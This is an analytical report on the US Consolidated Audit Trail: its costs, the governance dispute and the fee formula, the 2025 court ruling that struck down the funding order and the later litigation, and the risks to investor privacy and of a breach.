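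CAT LLC's audited operating expenses were $195 million in 2023 and $214 million in 2024. Of the 2024 total, $136 million went to cloud services and $7.7 million to lawyers. Most of the rest was FINRA CAT's fees.

Costs have since fallen. The SROs first approved a $248 million budget for 2025, then cut it to $228 million in May and $188 million in November. Their first budget for 2026 was $156 million, and CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026), revised on 31 March, lowers that to $147 million.

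Comparisons that start from $248 million overstate the savings, because CAT LLC never spent that much. Its forecasts had been too high before. CAT LLC's *2024 Financial and Operating Budget* (2024) predicted cloud costs of $154.6 million, $19 million more than the auditors later found. The drop from actual expenses in 2024 to the latest budget for 2026 is about 31 percent. This figure is approximate because the budget and the accounts treat software development differently.

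### What a million events costs

Total cost does not show whether FINRA CAT runs the system efficiently, because the amount of data has also changed. A better measure is the cost per million events:

cost per million events = annual cost ÷ millions of events

In 2024, costs of $214.2 million for 154 trillion events came to $1.39 per million events. The table's event counts are those CAT LLC gave the SEC, and the costs for 2023 and 2024 come from CAT LLC's audited accounts.

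| Year | Events | Cloud cost | Cloud cost per million events | Total cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 | |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 | $1.68 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $136 million | $0.88 | $1.39 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of events rose by 41 percent while the cloud bill barely changed, so the cloud cost per event fell by about 30 percent.

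The SEC's 2016 figures imply a much higher cost per record than the system had in 2024. The SEC now gives its 2016 estimate of the running cost as $55.8 million a year, or $3.82 per million records. By 2024 the system handled more than ten times as much data as planned, at a little under four times the estimated cost. "Records" in 2016 and "events" in 2024 may not mean quite the same thing, and large systems usually cost less per item than small ones. Even so, the SEC's main mistake was underestimating how much data there would be.

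Options account for much of the growth. A single stock can have hundreds of listed options with different prices and expiry dates, and market makers may update their quotes on many of them whenever the stock's price changes. SEC staff found that the public options feed carried a median of 8.8 billion quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025, nearly 28 times as many.

The cost of an event also depends on how FINRA CAT must process it. Storing market makers' quotes is fairly cheap, but for years FINRA CAT also had to link them into order histories. The SEC ended that requirement in December 2024 and allowed cheaper storage for some older files. CAT LLC expected the changes to save about $20 million in the first year and later raised the estimate to about $30 million, according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), a second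 order with the same title, issued on 27 March.

Late reports were another expense. CAT LLC estimated that rebuilding order histories to include them cost $12.5 million to $17 million a year.

CAT LLC says that about two-thirds of cloud fees go to the live system, which regulators use day to day. The remaining third presumably goes mostly to testing and development. If the proportion was the same in 2024, that third came to about $45 million that year.

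The average cost is a poor guide to the cost of additional data. From 2023 to 2024, the CAT gained 38 trillion events and its cloud bill rose by $7.5 million, or about 20 cents per million additional events. FINRA CAT was making the system more efficient at the same time, so the additional data probably cost more than that.

### Do the people who spend the money pay it?

Critics blame the governance of the CAT for its cost. Their argument goes roughly like this:

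1. The SROs control what CAT LLC spends.
2. Brokers pay most of the bill.
3. An organization takes less care with money when someone else will pay most of it.
4. So the CAT costs more than it would if the people who voted on its spending also paid for it.

Two SEC commissioners, Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce, raised a version of this objection when they voted against the funding arrangement in 2023. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* also blames the funding model for cost overruns. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers, says in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that flaws in funding and governance led to insular decisions.

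The SROs reply that they control much less than the first premise suggests. The SEC decides what the CAT must collect, how quickly FINRA CAT must link it and how long it must keep it, while traders decide how many orders and quotes to send. CAT LLC says it has cut the cost per event as far as the rules allow and that deeper cuts need the SEC's approval. In its order of 27 March, the SEC largely agrees about the cause, attributing the overruns mainly to increased trading activity.

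The falling cost per event only partly supports the SROs, because it shows that FINRA CAT became more efficient but not that it was efficient to begin with. The contract may not have helped. FINRA CAT receives fixed fees for operating the system, while CAT LLC pays a variable charge for cloud services, so FINRA CAT has no obvious financial reason to keep the cloud bill down.

Exchanges also have some control over trading volume. They earn money from trading and have pushed for longer hours, which could add to the data that the CAT has to process. An exchange keeps the income from any additional trades but pays only part of the cost of recording them.

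The second premise is true of the fee formula, which charges brokers two-thirds of the cost. The 2023 version also let the SROs pass their own third on to brokers, which was one of the reasons a court struck it down in 2025. But brokers received their first bills only in autumn 2024. Until then the SROs paid for everything through interest-free loans to CAT LLC, which owed them $772 million by the end of 2024. At 8 percent, the rate CAT LLC used to value its own future fees, the SROs forgo about $62 million a year in interest on that sum.

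The SROs paid the whole cost in the years when spending grew fastest. They expected to get much of it back, which may have made them less careful, but they could not know when or how much. By June 2026, CAT LLC had repaid them $161 million.

Spending fell once brokers were paying most of the costs. If the SROs were careless with other people's money, as the critics argue, it should have risen. This is not a clean test, because the SROs had other reasons to cut costs. Brokers were suing over the fees, and in May 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of the whole system.

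The SROs do not always agree among themselves, either. When they asked the SEC to approve a new funding formula in 2025, CAT LLC had to revise a sentence beginning "Each Participant agrees" because it suggested that every SRO had voted for the proposal.

Brokers have also had more influence than their lack of votes suggests. In 2025 CAT LLC drew up a plan to save $70 million to $90 million a year, partly by removing the code that follows a customer across brokers. It discussed the plan with the Advisory Committee, SIFMA and another industry group, then dropped it because they objected that parts of it would impose costs on brokers. Without the code, for example, regulators would probably have sent brokers more requests for blue sheets.

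If the SEC's requirements drive the cost, as the SROs say in their defense, then the critics' argument also applies to the SEC, which has been making expensive decisions without paying for them. Citadel Securities has argued that the SEC would weigh costs and benefits more carefully if the CAT were part of its own budget. Legis1 reported that in November 2026 the SEC proposed to own the system and pay for it with money from Congress.

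I think that broader version is the more convincing one, but it does not show how much of the bill is waste.

### What the savings gave up

The SEC loosened the rules twice in six months. In September 2025, acting on its own initiative, it gave the SROs relief on the deadline for first linking orders, the processing of late reports, an online search tool, and data storage. In March 2026 it approved a broader package that made much of this relief permanent. The savings from the two actions overlap, so adding them together would count some savings twice.

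Katten gives CAT LLC's estimates for each part of the March package.

| Change | Estimated saving per year | What regulators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting older data | $23.5–32 million | Most data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months |
| No rebuilding of order histories for late reports | $12.5–17 million | Late reports no longer join an order's history automatically |
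| A simpler way to generate customer codes | $4–6 million | Very little, since the codes remain |
| Closing the online search tool | $2.5–3.5 million | A tool that few people used |
| Provisional order IDs only on request | $2–3 million | Early links between reports every day |
| A cheaper timetable for supplying data | $1.5–2 million | Some speed |
| No reports of rejected messages | $0.5 million | A record of the rejections |

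These add up to between $46.5 million and $64 million. FINRA CAT's operating fees should also fall by about $7 million, which accounts for most of the gap between that range and CAT LLC's overall estimate of $55 million to $73 million.

Deleting old data saves the most money, but it is also the change most likely to hurt an investigation. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a trader's orders could disappear from the CAT two years before that deadline. Investigators could still ask each firm for its own records, but they would have to assemble the evidence firm by firm, as they did in 2010. The limit for market makers' quotes is only six months, so a regulator who receives a complaint about options quotes eight months after the event may find that the CAT no longer has them.

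The other losses seem easier to accept. The SEC agreed that closing the search tool would not seriously affect regulators because they have other ways to reach the data. It also softened some of the cuts CAT LLC had wanted. For instance, CAT LLC had proposed that only senior SEC officers could ask for provisional order IDs, and the SEC removed that limit.

A separate change in January 2026 removed customers' names and addresses from the CAT and should eventually save $7 million to $9 million a year. The SEC predicted that the change would add $0.5 million to costs in 2026, because the work would come before the savings, according to FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*.

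The March package also included a "spending cap", which requires CAT LLC to get the SEC's approval before making system changes that would materially raise operating costs. The cap does not set a maximum budget, and it exempts routine increases, such as annual adjustments to suppliers' fees. It also does not appear to cover cost increases caused only by more trading, which the SEC considers the main reason for the overruns. CAT LLC's revised 2026 budget already allows for possible system changes to handle trading 23 hours a day, five days a week.

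## Dividing the bill, and the ruling that struck it down

The SEC approved the CAT NMS Plan in 2016 without settling how brokers and the SROs would split the cost. The SROs needed almost seven more years and five proposals to get a formula approved. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's approval of the formula. In March 2026 the SEC approved nearly the same formula, but only for two years.

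### Who should pay?

Each way of dividing the cost of a shared record rewards different behavior. Charging firms for the messages they send is the most direct, because FINRA CAT has to process and store every one. A firm that sends fewer messages saves money for itself and for the system. But a charge on every quote update gives market makers a reason to quote less, which could leave investors with worse prices.

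Market share, meaning an exchange's share of all trading, is easier to measure. Billing by market share keeps fees low for small exchanges, but it also means an exchange pays very little for quotes that rarely lead to trades, however many of them the CAT has to store.

A fee on executed volume has the same weakness. It depends on the number of shares bought and sold, so a firm pays nothing for orders it cancels. Suppose two brokers split a $1,000 bill. Cedar, a market maker, sends 9,900 messages and trades 1,000 shares. Dogwood, which works for pension funds, sends 100 messages and trades 9,000 shares. Cedar pays $990 and Dogwood $10 if they split the bill by messages, but Cedar pays $100 and Dogwood $900 if they split it by executed volume.

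Firms could also pay according to how much they benefit. FINRA complained to the SEC that the SROs had never properly analyzed this idea, which the finance professor Lawrence Harris had raised in 2022. Citadel Securities said brokers were to pay two-thirds of the cost, though nobody had suggested that they get two-thirds of the benefit. CAT LLC replied that the system benefits everyone in the market and that measuring each firm's share would be impractical. It is probably right about the measurement, because many of the people protected when a regulator catches a manipulator never find out, and firms that pay according to their benefit have a reason to understate it.

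The last option is general taxation. According to Legis1, the SEC proposed this in November 2026, and comments are due by 25 January 2027. Tax funding would give the SEC more reason to watch the cost. But people who own no stocks would contribute, and a tight budget could leave the system short of money.

### Why the first formula failed

The 2016 plan combined two of these methods. Brokers would pay according to their message traffic, while exchanges and alternative trading systems would pay according to market share. Fees in both groups would be fixed within tiers, and the busiest firms in both groups would pay roughly comparable amounts. The tiers weakened the incentive to send fewer messages, because a firm's fee would change only when the firm changed tiers.

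The plan didn't set the percentage that each group would pay, so the SROs had to propose one. They filed, withdrew and refiled several versions. A 2021 version kept parts of the original model but changed how the SROs and brokers would split the cost. Industry groups objected or asked for a clearer explanation, according to *Consolidated Audit Proposed Funding Model* (2021), a summary by the compliance company Waystone. According to Citadel Securities, brokers would have paid 78 percent under this version, and the SROs later conceded that it might harm competition and liquidity (how easily people can trade).

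By 2022 the SROs had switched to executed volume and a three-way split. Citadel Securities pointed out that this barely changed the overall division. Brokers would pay two-thirds directly. FINRA would owe about 11 percent, for off-exchange trades, and would pass it on to brokers. Brokers would therefore again bear 78 percent, and the exchanges 22 percent.

The new formula therefore did more to change which brokers paid than to move costs from brokers to exchanges. It helped firms that quote a lot and trade little. It was worse for the relatively small number of brokers that execute most trades, which is one reason Citadel Securities gave for opposing it.

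FINRA also complained that the formula gave it the largest bill of any SRO and that the SROs had not explained why a split into thirds was fair.

### The Executed Share Model

The SEC approved the new formula, the Executed Share Model, in September 2023. The Operating Committee first works out a rate:

fee rate = budgeted cost ÷ projected executed equivalent shares

The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the SRO then each owe a third of that rate for every share in a trade:

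each party's fee = executed equivalent shares in the trade × fee rate ÷ 3

The SRO that pays is the exchange where the trade took place, or FINRA if the trade took place off an exchange. The broker that pays is the one named in the trade report, even if it received the order from another broker. If only one broker in an off-exchange trade reports to the CAT, that broker pays both brokers' thirds.

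"Equivalent" shares put different products on one scale. A share of a listed stock counts as one, and an options contract counts as the number of shares it covers, usually 100. An over-the-counter share counts as one-hundredth of a share. Many over-the-counter stocks trade for pennies in enormous quantities, so without this discount their traders would pay a large part of the bill even though the stocks make up little of the market's value.

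The SEC defends executed volume as a reasonable stand-in for the costs a firm creates. It also favors the measure for its simplicity, because trade reports already name the brokers and a firm can check its own bill. The simplicity argument is stronger. In a footnote to its 2026 fee filing, FINRA says that executed shares are "not directly correlated" with the number of events in the CAT or the cost of cloud services. Trades are a small subset of events, and events can grow quickly while trading volume stays flat.

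CAT LLC also argues that brokers should pay because their varied ways of handling orders force the system to support hundreds of reporting scenarios, they file more late and corrected data than the exchanges, and only they have customers to identify. Citadel Securities answered that the Operating Committee blames strict processing requirements for the cost when that suits it. It also said that if complexity were the cause, the fee should fall evenly on brokers instead of on the few with the most volume. Both sides are partly right, but neither argument leads to the figure of two-thirds, which comes from counting the parties to a trade.

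### From a $94 million budget to a fee

The current fee, CAT Fee 2026-1, covers May to December 2026. In a notice published on 12 May, the SEC (2026) sets out the calculation:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Budgeted costs, May to December | $94.0 million |
| Plus a reserve of 25 percent | $23.5 million |
| Minus money already in reserve | $102.4 million |
| Left to collect | $15.1 million |
| Projected executed equivalent shares | 3.99 trillion |
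| Fee rate per share | $0.0000038 |
| One-third, rounded to six decimal places | $0.000001 |

The share projection is simply two-thirds of the volume for the 12 months to February 2026, because the fee covers two-thirds of a year.

Rounding cuts the fee by 21 percent, because a third of the rate is about $0.00000127 and is rounded to $0.000001. At the projected volume, brokers would pay about $8 million instead of the $10.1 million that the formula assigns them. CAT LLC adds any shortfall to later budgets. The Operating Committee rounds the fee to six decimal places because using more could cause problems for firms' systems.

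The fee is low mainly because CAT LLC collected too much in 2025, when trading was heavier than projected and costs came in below budget. CAT LLC began 2026 with $155 million in reserve, more than its budget for the year, and the CAT NMS Plan required it to use the surplus to reduce future fees. Without the surplus, the rate would have been $0.000010, ten times as high, according to FINRA CAT's *CAT Fee Alert 2026-1* (2026). The two rates in 2025 were $0.000022 and $0.000009, so the current one will probably not last.

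In the earlier example, Birch bought 600 shares of XYZ on the exchange North. Brokers now pay two fees on such a trade, one for the CAT's current costs and another, at $0.000002 a share, for its past costs. The table shows Birch's fees for that trade and two others. The seller's broker would pay the same amounts.

| Trade | Equivalent shares | Current costs | Past costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
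| 600 shares of XYZ | 600 | $0.0006 | $0.0012 | $0.0018 |
| 6 ordinary options contracts | 600 | $0.0006 | $0.0012 | $0.0018 |
| 600 over-the-counter shares | 6 | $0.000006 | $0.000012 | $0.000018 |

Birch pays less than a fifth of a cent on a purchase worth up to $12,000. Alder, which took the order from the customer, pays nothing directly. Nobody pays for the 250 shares that the customer cancelled, although cancelling them produced five of the fourteen reports.

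The fees are more noticeable for large firms. A broker that trades a billion shares in a month currently owes $3,000. At the rate for early 2025, the fee for current costs alone would have been $22,000.

### Paying for the past

The SROs use the same three-way split to recover part of the money they lent CAT LLC before brokers began contributing. For every $300 of past costs they are allowed to recover, the two groups of brokers pay $200, which CAT LLC uses to repay the loans. The SROs cover their own third by canceling the other $100 of loans.

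CAT LLC bills brokers for past costs according to their current trading, not their trading when the SROs spent the money. A firm that opened in 2026 therefore helps pay for work done in 2020, while a firm that closed in 2023 pays nothing. This is easier to administer than reconstructing old bills, but the firms that pay for a cost may not be the ones that caused it.

The first round covers costs from before 2022. CAT LLC had billed brokers for $173 million of their $212 million share when that fee ended. It started a new fee in May 2026 to collect the remaining $39 million, and FINRA CAT's *CAT Fee Alert 2026-2* (2026) estimates this will take about two years.

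The timing is tight, because the SEC has banned billing brokers after 31 March 2028. If trading continued at its volume for the 12 months to February 2026, the fee would raise about $24 million a year and end around January 2028. If trading fell back to its 2024 level, roughly $7 million would still be outstanding at the deadline. The SROs would also have to collect any charge for costs since 2022 in the same period.

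### What the court objected to

Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, challenged the 2023 funding order in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Atlanta. The court ruled for them on 25 July 2025. Judge Brasher, writing for the three-judge panel, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to act reasonably and explain their decisions.

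The main problem was that the SROs could pass their whole third on to their members, in which case brokers and their customers would pay for everything. The SEC acknowledged this possibility in a footnote to its order, even though it had said that both the SROs and brokers must fund the CAT. The court found that the SEC had changed its policy without a good explanation.

The court also found that the SEC had ignored the effect on incentives. When commenters worried that the SROs would have little reason to control spending, the SEC replied that the SROs would still pay a third, but Brasher pointed out that the same order let them avoid paying it.

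The SEC and the SROs had reasonable answers. The SEC said it had always allowed SROs to recover their costs from members, as long as the fees met the legal standards. An SRO must file each new fee with the SEC, and the SROs argued that the court should not assume the SEC would approve unlawful ones. CAT LLC thought it sensible to judge each fee when an SRO proposed it. By then only FINRA had tried to pass on its full share, first with a short-lived fee in December 2024 to recover $4.4 million and then with another filing in July 2025.

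The court was not convinced that later reviews would protect brokers. A new fee takes effect as soon as an SRO files it, unless the SEC suspends it. The SEC reviews one SRO's fee at a time, so it may never consider the overall split between SROs and brokers. If the SEC decides not to review a fee, brokers cannot challenge that decision in court. The court also held that it could judge the order only by the reasons the SEC gave when issuing it, and the SEC had mostly responded to the objection by describing the CAT's benefits.

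The court's argument that the SEC's position was an about-face is weaker. When the SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, it wrote that the SROs "may seek to recover some or all of these costs from their members". Its 2016 analysis assumed they would recover all the development costs they had paid by then. Brasher read the SEC's earlier statements alongside its promise that both groups would share the cost, which is a fair reading but not the only one. The point about incentives does not depend on that history and is much harder to answer.

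The second ground concerned the SEC's economic analysis. The SEC had last done a full analysis in 2016, when it expected the CAT to cost far less. In 2023 it knew the actual costs but declined to redo the analysis, adding only some supplementary information. It argued that it was deciding how to divide the cost, not whether to have a CAT, and that the 2016 analysis had used the best information available then.

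The court accepted that the old analysis might have been sound when the SEC wrote it. But it said the SEC could not rely on that analysis after costs had multiplied and the new order had changed who might pay them. For instance, the SEC had called the fees "relatively small" without considering that they would probably rise with the CAT's costs.

The SEC could have avoided much of this trouble with little effort. It had the cost figures, and a sentence barring SROs from passing on their share would have dealt with the first objection.

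### What the court left open

The court did not decide whether the CAT is lawful, or whether the challengers had raised that question in time. It also did not rule on their arguments under the Securities Exchange Act, the law that requires SRO fees to be reasonable and fairly divided. The SEC later stressed that the court had not criticized the three-way split itself.

Striking down the order was a close call. Brasher wrote that the outdated economic analysis alone might not have justified this, because a new analysis might have led to the same result. The possibility that brokers would pay the whole bill was the deciding factor. He also thought that losing the order would cause little disruption, since the CAT had operated for years without a funding formula.

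The court delayed the effect of its ruling to give the SEC time to respond, and the judgment took effect on 1 December 2025. CAT LLC suspended its bills and used its surplus to cover costs until the end of April.

### The same formula, for two years

CAT LLC had filed a replacement in September 2025. It kept the Executed Share Model but added a promise that no SRO would create a new fee to pass its share of CAT costs on to its members. The SEC approved the replacement on 16 March 2026. The SEC also addressed the court's second objection by writing a new economic analysis of what would happen over the two years if brokers ended up paying for everything.

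The ban covers only direct charges. An exchange can still raise its other fees to cover its CAT bill, though the SEC said it was not approving such increases in advance and would have to review each one. The SEC noted that brokers can likewise raise their prices to cover their share. In its view, the CAT NMS Plan determines who is billed first, not who finally bears the cost.

The ban probably makes some difference for exchanges. An exchange that raises its trading fees may lose orders to a competitor, so it has a reason to keep its CAT bill down. FINRA is a nonprofit that charges its members for regulating them, and it has no competitor. Brokers will probably end up paying FINRA's share, which brings their part of the total back to about 78 percent.

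The SEC also added the 2028 deadline because it was already reviewing the whole CAT, including who should pay for it, and thought it too early to adopt a permanent formula. Citadel Securities, SIFMA and others wanted the SEC to wait until the review was finished. FINRA and the Cboe exchanges suggested a temporary arrangement instead.

CAT LLC opposed a time limit, warning in December that the SROs might refuse to lend it more money once its reserve ran out, and that the CAT might then have to close. The budget it approved that month supported the warning, since steady spending would have used up the reserve around October 2026. By March 2026 the danger was less urgent, because the reserve was larger and expected costs were lower, so the money would have lasted the whole year.

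The SEC agreed that regulators could not do without the CAT during the review, so it allowed the fees but set them to end in March 2028. Extending them would require another amendment to the plan or a new SEC rule. Without either, brokers will stop paying and the SROs will have to cover the full cost, which gives the SROs a strong reason to help settle the question before then.

### Back to court

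Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association filed a new challenge on 24 March 2026, eight days after the SEC's order. The case, No. 26-10936, is before the same court. In the association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*, its president describes the fees as a tax on investors every time they trade.

The association had already told the SEC that neither Rule 613 nor the 2016 plan lets the SROs charge brokers for any of these expenses. That position is hard to reconcile with the 2025 ruling it won, in which the court read both documents as requiring brokers and SROs to share the cost. Citadel Securities' objection to the size of the brokers' share seems more promising, because the court has not yet ruled on whether the split is fair. Citadel Securities says the SEC should also consider what brokers spend on reporting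 to the CAT and the regulatory fees they already pay to exchanges. CAT LLC answers that its fees should cover only the cost of the CAT.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed a brief supporting the challengers, as did a business group called the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, several state attorneys general and some members of Congress, according to the American Securities Association's *Members of Congress, State AGs and Leading Free-Market Organizations File Amicus Brief*. SIFMA backed the challengers' request to stop the SROs from collecting fees until the court decides the case, according to its *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026). The timing matters because Brasher noted in 2025 that SROs have broad immunity from lawsuits over their regulatory work, so brokers might struggle to get their money back even if they won.

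On 14 July, a different panel of three judges refused to pause the order. In its ruling, the Eleventh Circuit's *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the panel said in one sentence that the challengers had not shown enough to justify a pause. Courts weigh several factors in such requests, including the chance of winning and the harm from waiting, and the judges did not say which the challengers had failed to show. The case appears to be undecided as of early December 2026, so brokers still have to pay.

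## Personal data and the risk of a breach

The American Securities Association, which is suing over the CAT's fees, also wants the SEC to stop tracking individual investors. Critics of the database often conflate three concerns: that thieves will steal the data, that people with access will misuse it, and that the government should not hold it at all. The third rests largely on the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and better security would not resolve it. The risks of theft and misuse depend on what the database contains and who can use it.

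### What brokers had to report about their customers

The 2016 CAT NMS Plan would have made brokers report each customer's name, address, date of birth, account number and taxpayer number, which for most Americans is their Social Security number. The plan called for storing these details in a separate database from orders and trades. The SEC has since dropped the requirement to report nearly all of them.

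| Information | When the SEC dropped the requirement |
|---|---|
| Individuals' Social Security and other taxpayer numbers, full birth dates, account numbers | March 2020 |
| Names, addresses and birth years of US individuals | February 2025 |
| The same details for foreign individuals, names and addresses of companies, companies' taxpayer numbers | January 2026 |
| Numbers the SEC assigns to very large traders | March 2026 |

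Brokers never had to report Social Security numbers to the CAT, because the 2020 change came before they began sending customer details. Some may still have reported them by mistake. CAT LLC warned that a broker could type a person's number into the field for a company's taxpayer number, which also has nine digits.

In February 2025 the SEC decided that the benefits of collecting names, addresses and birth years no longer justified the risks. It mainly worried that a thief could use these details to impersonate a customer or a broker and get into an account, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025). But brokers could choose whether to stop reporting the details, and many continued because changing their systems would have cost money. In September 2025, CAT LLC said that about 12 percent of customer records contained the dummy values FINRA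 CAT had suggested as replacements.

The January 2026 order went further by removing the fields and requiring CAT LLC to either delete the information already there or make it "inaccessible to regulatory users." Making it inaccessible to those users would not necessarily keep it from a hacker. CAT LLC planned to hide the old details from regulators first, then reject new reports that contained them, and finally delete what remained. It expected to start deleting 9 to 12 months after moving the other data to a new database, and to finish two or three months later. On that schedule, some old names and addresses are probably still in the system in December 2026.

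### A code in place of a taxpayer number

Regulators can still follow a customer across brokers using the CCID, which FINRA CAT creates without receiving anyone's taxpayer number. CAT NMS Plan's *CAIS TID Creation Webinar* (2021) describes the two steps that produce the CCID, one at the broker and one at the CAT.

Suppose Alder's customer also has an account at another broker, Elm.

1. Alder runs the customer's Social Security number through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a scrambled code of fixed length. Elm does the same. The same number always gives the same code, so both brokers get the same result, called a transformed identifier.
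2. Both brokers send the transformed identifier to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from their other reports. That system checks whether it has seen the identifier before. If not, it creates a CCID. If it has, it uses the existing one.
3. FINRA CAT attaches the CCID to the customer's account codes at Alder and Elm, and then to the orders and trades in both accounts.

Neither broker learns the CCID. An investigator can use it to see the customer's trades at both firms, but not the customer's name. To get the name, the investigator looks up the account codes linked to the CCID and asks one of the brokers to identify the account's owner. Brokers normally have ten business days to answer a blue sheet request.

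Regulators who already have a person's Social Security number can also enter it into the CAT's query tool to get that person's CCID, as the SEC notes in its January 2026 order.

### Can someone reverse the code?

A hash function is hard to run backwards, but there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers. Anyone with the formula can hash all of them and list which code belongs to which number. An ordinary computer can easily compute a million hashes a second, and at that rate the list would take about 17 minutes.

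The Financial Information Forum (FIF), whose members include brokers, exchanges and technology companies, raised this problem with the SEC in 2025. FIF asked CAT LLC to delete the transformed identifiers after using them to create CCIDs. CAT LLC replied that it could not, because each new report on a customer would then produce a new CCID, even for the same account at the same broker. It also said that it keeps the identifiers separate from the rest of the data, and that only a few approved FINRA CAT staff can get temporary access to them, to fix operational problems.

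The SEC accepted this answer, but FIF is right about the weakness. In a footnote about checking for errors, the SEC says that FINRA CAT could "trivially" work out the transformed identifiers for all valid Social Security numbers. FIF had also suggested, more modestly, that CAT LLC stop keeping the identifiers "in their current form". CAT LLC could, for example, scramble each identifier again with a secret key before storing it. The system would still recognize returning customers, but a thief would need the key as well as the list.

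The CAT stores data from which a thief could recover Social Security numbers, though it does not store the numbers themselves. To connect the numbers to people's trades, the thief would also need the trading data and the table that matches identifiers to CCIDs.

### Would the trades alone identify anyone?

Even without names or transformed identifiers, the trading database has two features that make people easy to identify. It records exact quantities and times to the millisecond, and it links all of a customer's trades under one code. Outsiders cannot check how much someone could learn from the real data, because the rules restrict the CAT to regulatory use.

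Suppose a thief knows that a neighbor bought 600 shares of XYZ last Tuesday. If 20,000 customers bought XYZ that day, perhaps 200 of them bought exactly 600 shares, and the neighbor could be any of them. Now suppose the thief knows of another purchase, in a different stock, that only one in 500 of those customers would have made. On average that leaves 0.4 wrong candidates alongside the right one:

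expected wrong matches = 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4

A third known trade would almost always be enough to identify the neighbor in the data. The thief could then read the neighbor's entire trading history in stocks and options.

Company executives are even easier to identify because they generally have to publish trades in their own company's stock within two business days, including the date, price and number of shares. A single unusual trade could be enough to match an executive to a CCID and reveal trades in other companies' stocks that the executive doesn't have to publish. An investor who buys small amounts of popular funds and never discusses it would be much harder to identify.

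A thief could also identify large investment managers, because they publish their US stock holdings every quarter. The thief could compare the changes in those holdings with each customer's purchases and sales over the same three months. Few customers would have bought and sold the same dozens of stocks in the same proportions. The match would be less clear for a manager that trades through many legal entities, because each could have its own CCID.

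Copying a fund's strategy is harder than identifying the fund. The CAT shows what a fund bought and sold, how it split its orders, which ones it cancelled and how it responded to prices. It does not show the fund's reasons, or its trades in futures, bonds and other products outside the CAT. A rival could still learn a lot from three years of orders, especially about how a fund hides a large purchase by spreading it over many days. A thief with continuing access might not need to understand the strategy. If a fund usually takes three weeks to build up a position, even data several days old would let the thief buy ahead of the fund's remaining orders.

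Removing names makes identity theft harder but does little to protect trading strategies. A professional thief might find a fund's orders more valuable than a list of customers' addresses, and institutions do most of the trading. By the SEC's rough classification, legal entities accounted for 89 percent of the dollar value of stock trading in the second quarter of 2025, and individuals for 11 percent.

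### Who can use the data

SEC staff, regulatory staff at the SROs, FINRA CAT employees and some contractors can use the CAT. The system must handle at least 3,000 users at once, according to Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers*. This is the required capacity, not a count of people with access, but it gives an idea of the scale.

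Users who have permission to search the trades need separate permission to search customer records. The CAT NMS Plan also requires multi-factor login, encryption, access limits based on a person's job, and barriers that keep unauthorized staff away from the data. FINRA CAT logs access and queries. Users may use the data only for surveillance and regulation, except that an SRO may use the raw data it reported for commercial purposes if other rules allow it.

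These rules matter because most of the SROs with access are also businesses. An exchange has an incentive to misuse the data, because it could gain an advantage from knowing which brokers send their best orders to its competitors. One commenter, Kelvin To of Data Boiler Technologies, asked the SEC whether the CCID could help exchanges target and attract orders. The comment gave no example of this happening, and it would break the rules.

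SIFMA worries more about regulators following individuals. Once investigators learn who is behind a CCID, they can in theory watch that person's trading indefinitely, including trades that have nothing to do with the original question. The NYSE group goes too far when it says that CCIDs contain no personal information and "therefore pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk". A code that follows one person across every broker is sensitive even without a name, because someone only has to identify the person once. The SEC answers that the access rules and logs are reasonably designed to prevent such misuse.

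Logs can show who ran a search but not always why. An investigator looking into a suspicious trade and one checking up on a former spouse might run the same query. In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked what controls would stop staff from targeting someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". It also asked whether software could help spot misuse and what audits regulators should carry out.

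Copies of the data outside the CAT are another weak point because each gives an attacker another target. SROs can download data into their own systems, where their security policies need only be "comparable" to the CAT's. FINRA CAT's logs may not record what happens to the data after a download. The SEC asked in April whether it should require uniform security and do more to track downloaded data.

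In 2020 the SEC proposed stricter security rules for the CAT, which would have moved much of the SROs' analysis into secure workspaces inside the system and set detailed procedures for looking up customers. In June 2025 it formally withdrew the proposal with more than a dozen others, including cybersecurity rules for brokers and exchanges, as Hemmerich and Pinedo reported in *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). Less than a year later, the SEC asked the public about many of the same problems.

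### Breaches and leaks

No breach of the CAT is publicly known. The SEC said in January 2026 that it knew of none, and the examples critics have used since then come from other systems. This is a good record for a database that brokers have been filling since 2020, but a theft could have gone unnoticed, or an employee could have misused a legitimate login.

The SEC's other systems have a worse record. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to file financial reports. The SEC disclosed the breach in 2017 and later sued a hacker and several traders, accusing them of making at least $4.1 million by trading on earnings announcements before the public saw them. The hackers wanted market information rather than people's identities, and the CAT's market information would attract them too.

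The American Securities Association has pointed to a more recent leak. According to Randall, an SEC employee opened the enforcement division's case management system from home without authorization and let her adult son look at an active investigation while she was out of the room. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025 and sent more pictures to other people, including one with the contact details of an SEC employee working on the case. The SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, released a report on the leak in July 2026. Federal prosecutors declined to charge the mother, who has since retired, or her son.

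The association said the leak was "exactly" what it had been warning about. It called on the SEC to abolish individual customer codes and order an emergency security audit of the CAT. The leak involved a different system with its own controls, so it does not show that the CAT is insecure. But the CAT shares the same risk, because encryption and multi-factor login do not help much when an employee logs in and then shows someone else the screen.

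Removing names from the CAT limits the damage from a leak like this. A screenshot of CAT trades would show codes instead of names, though someone who knew about a few of the trades might still recognize the customer. Abolishing the CCID would offer more protection, but regulators would lose their main way of following one person across brokers.

### What investigators lost

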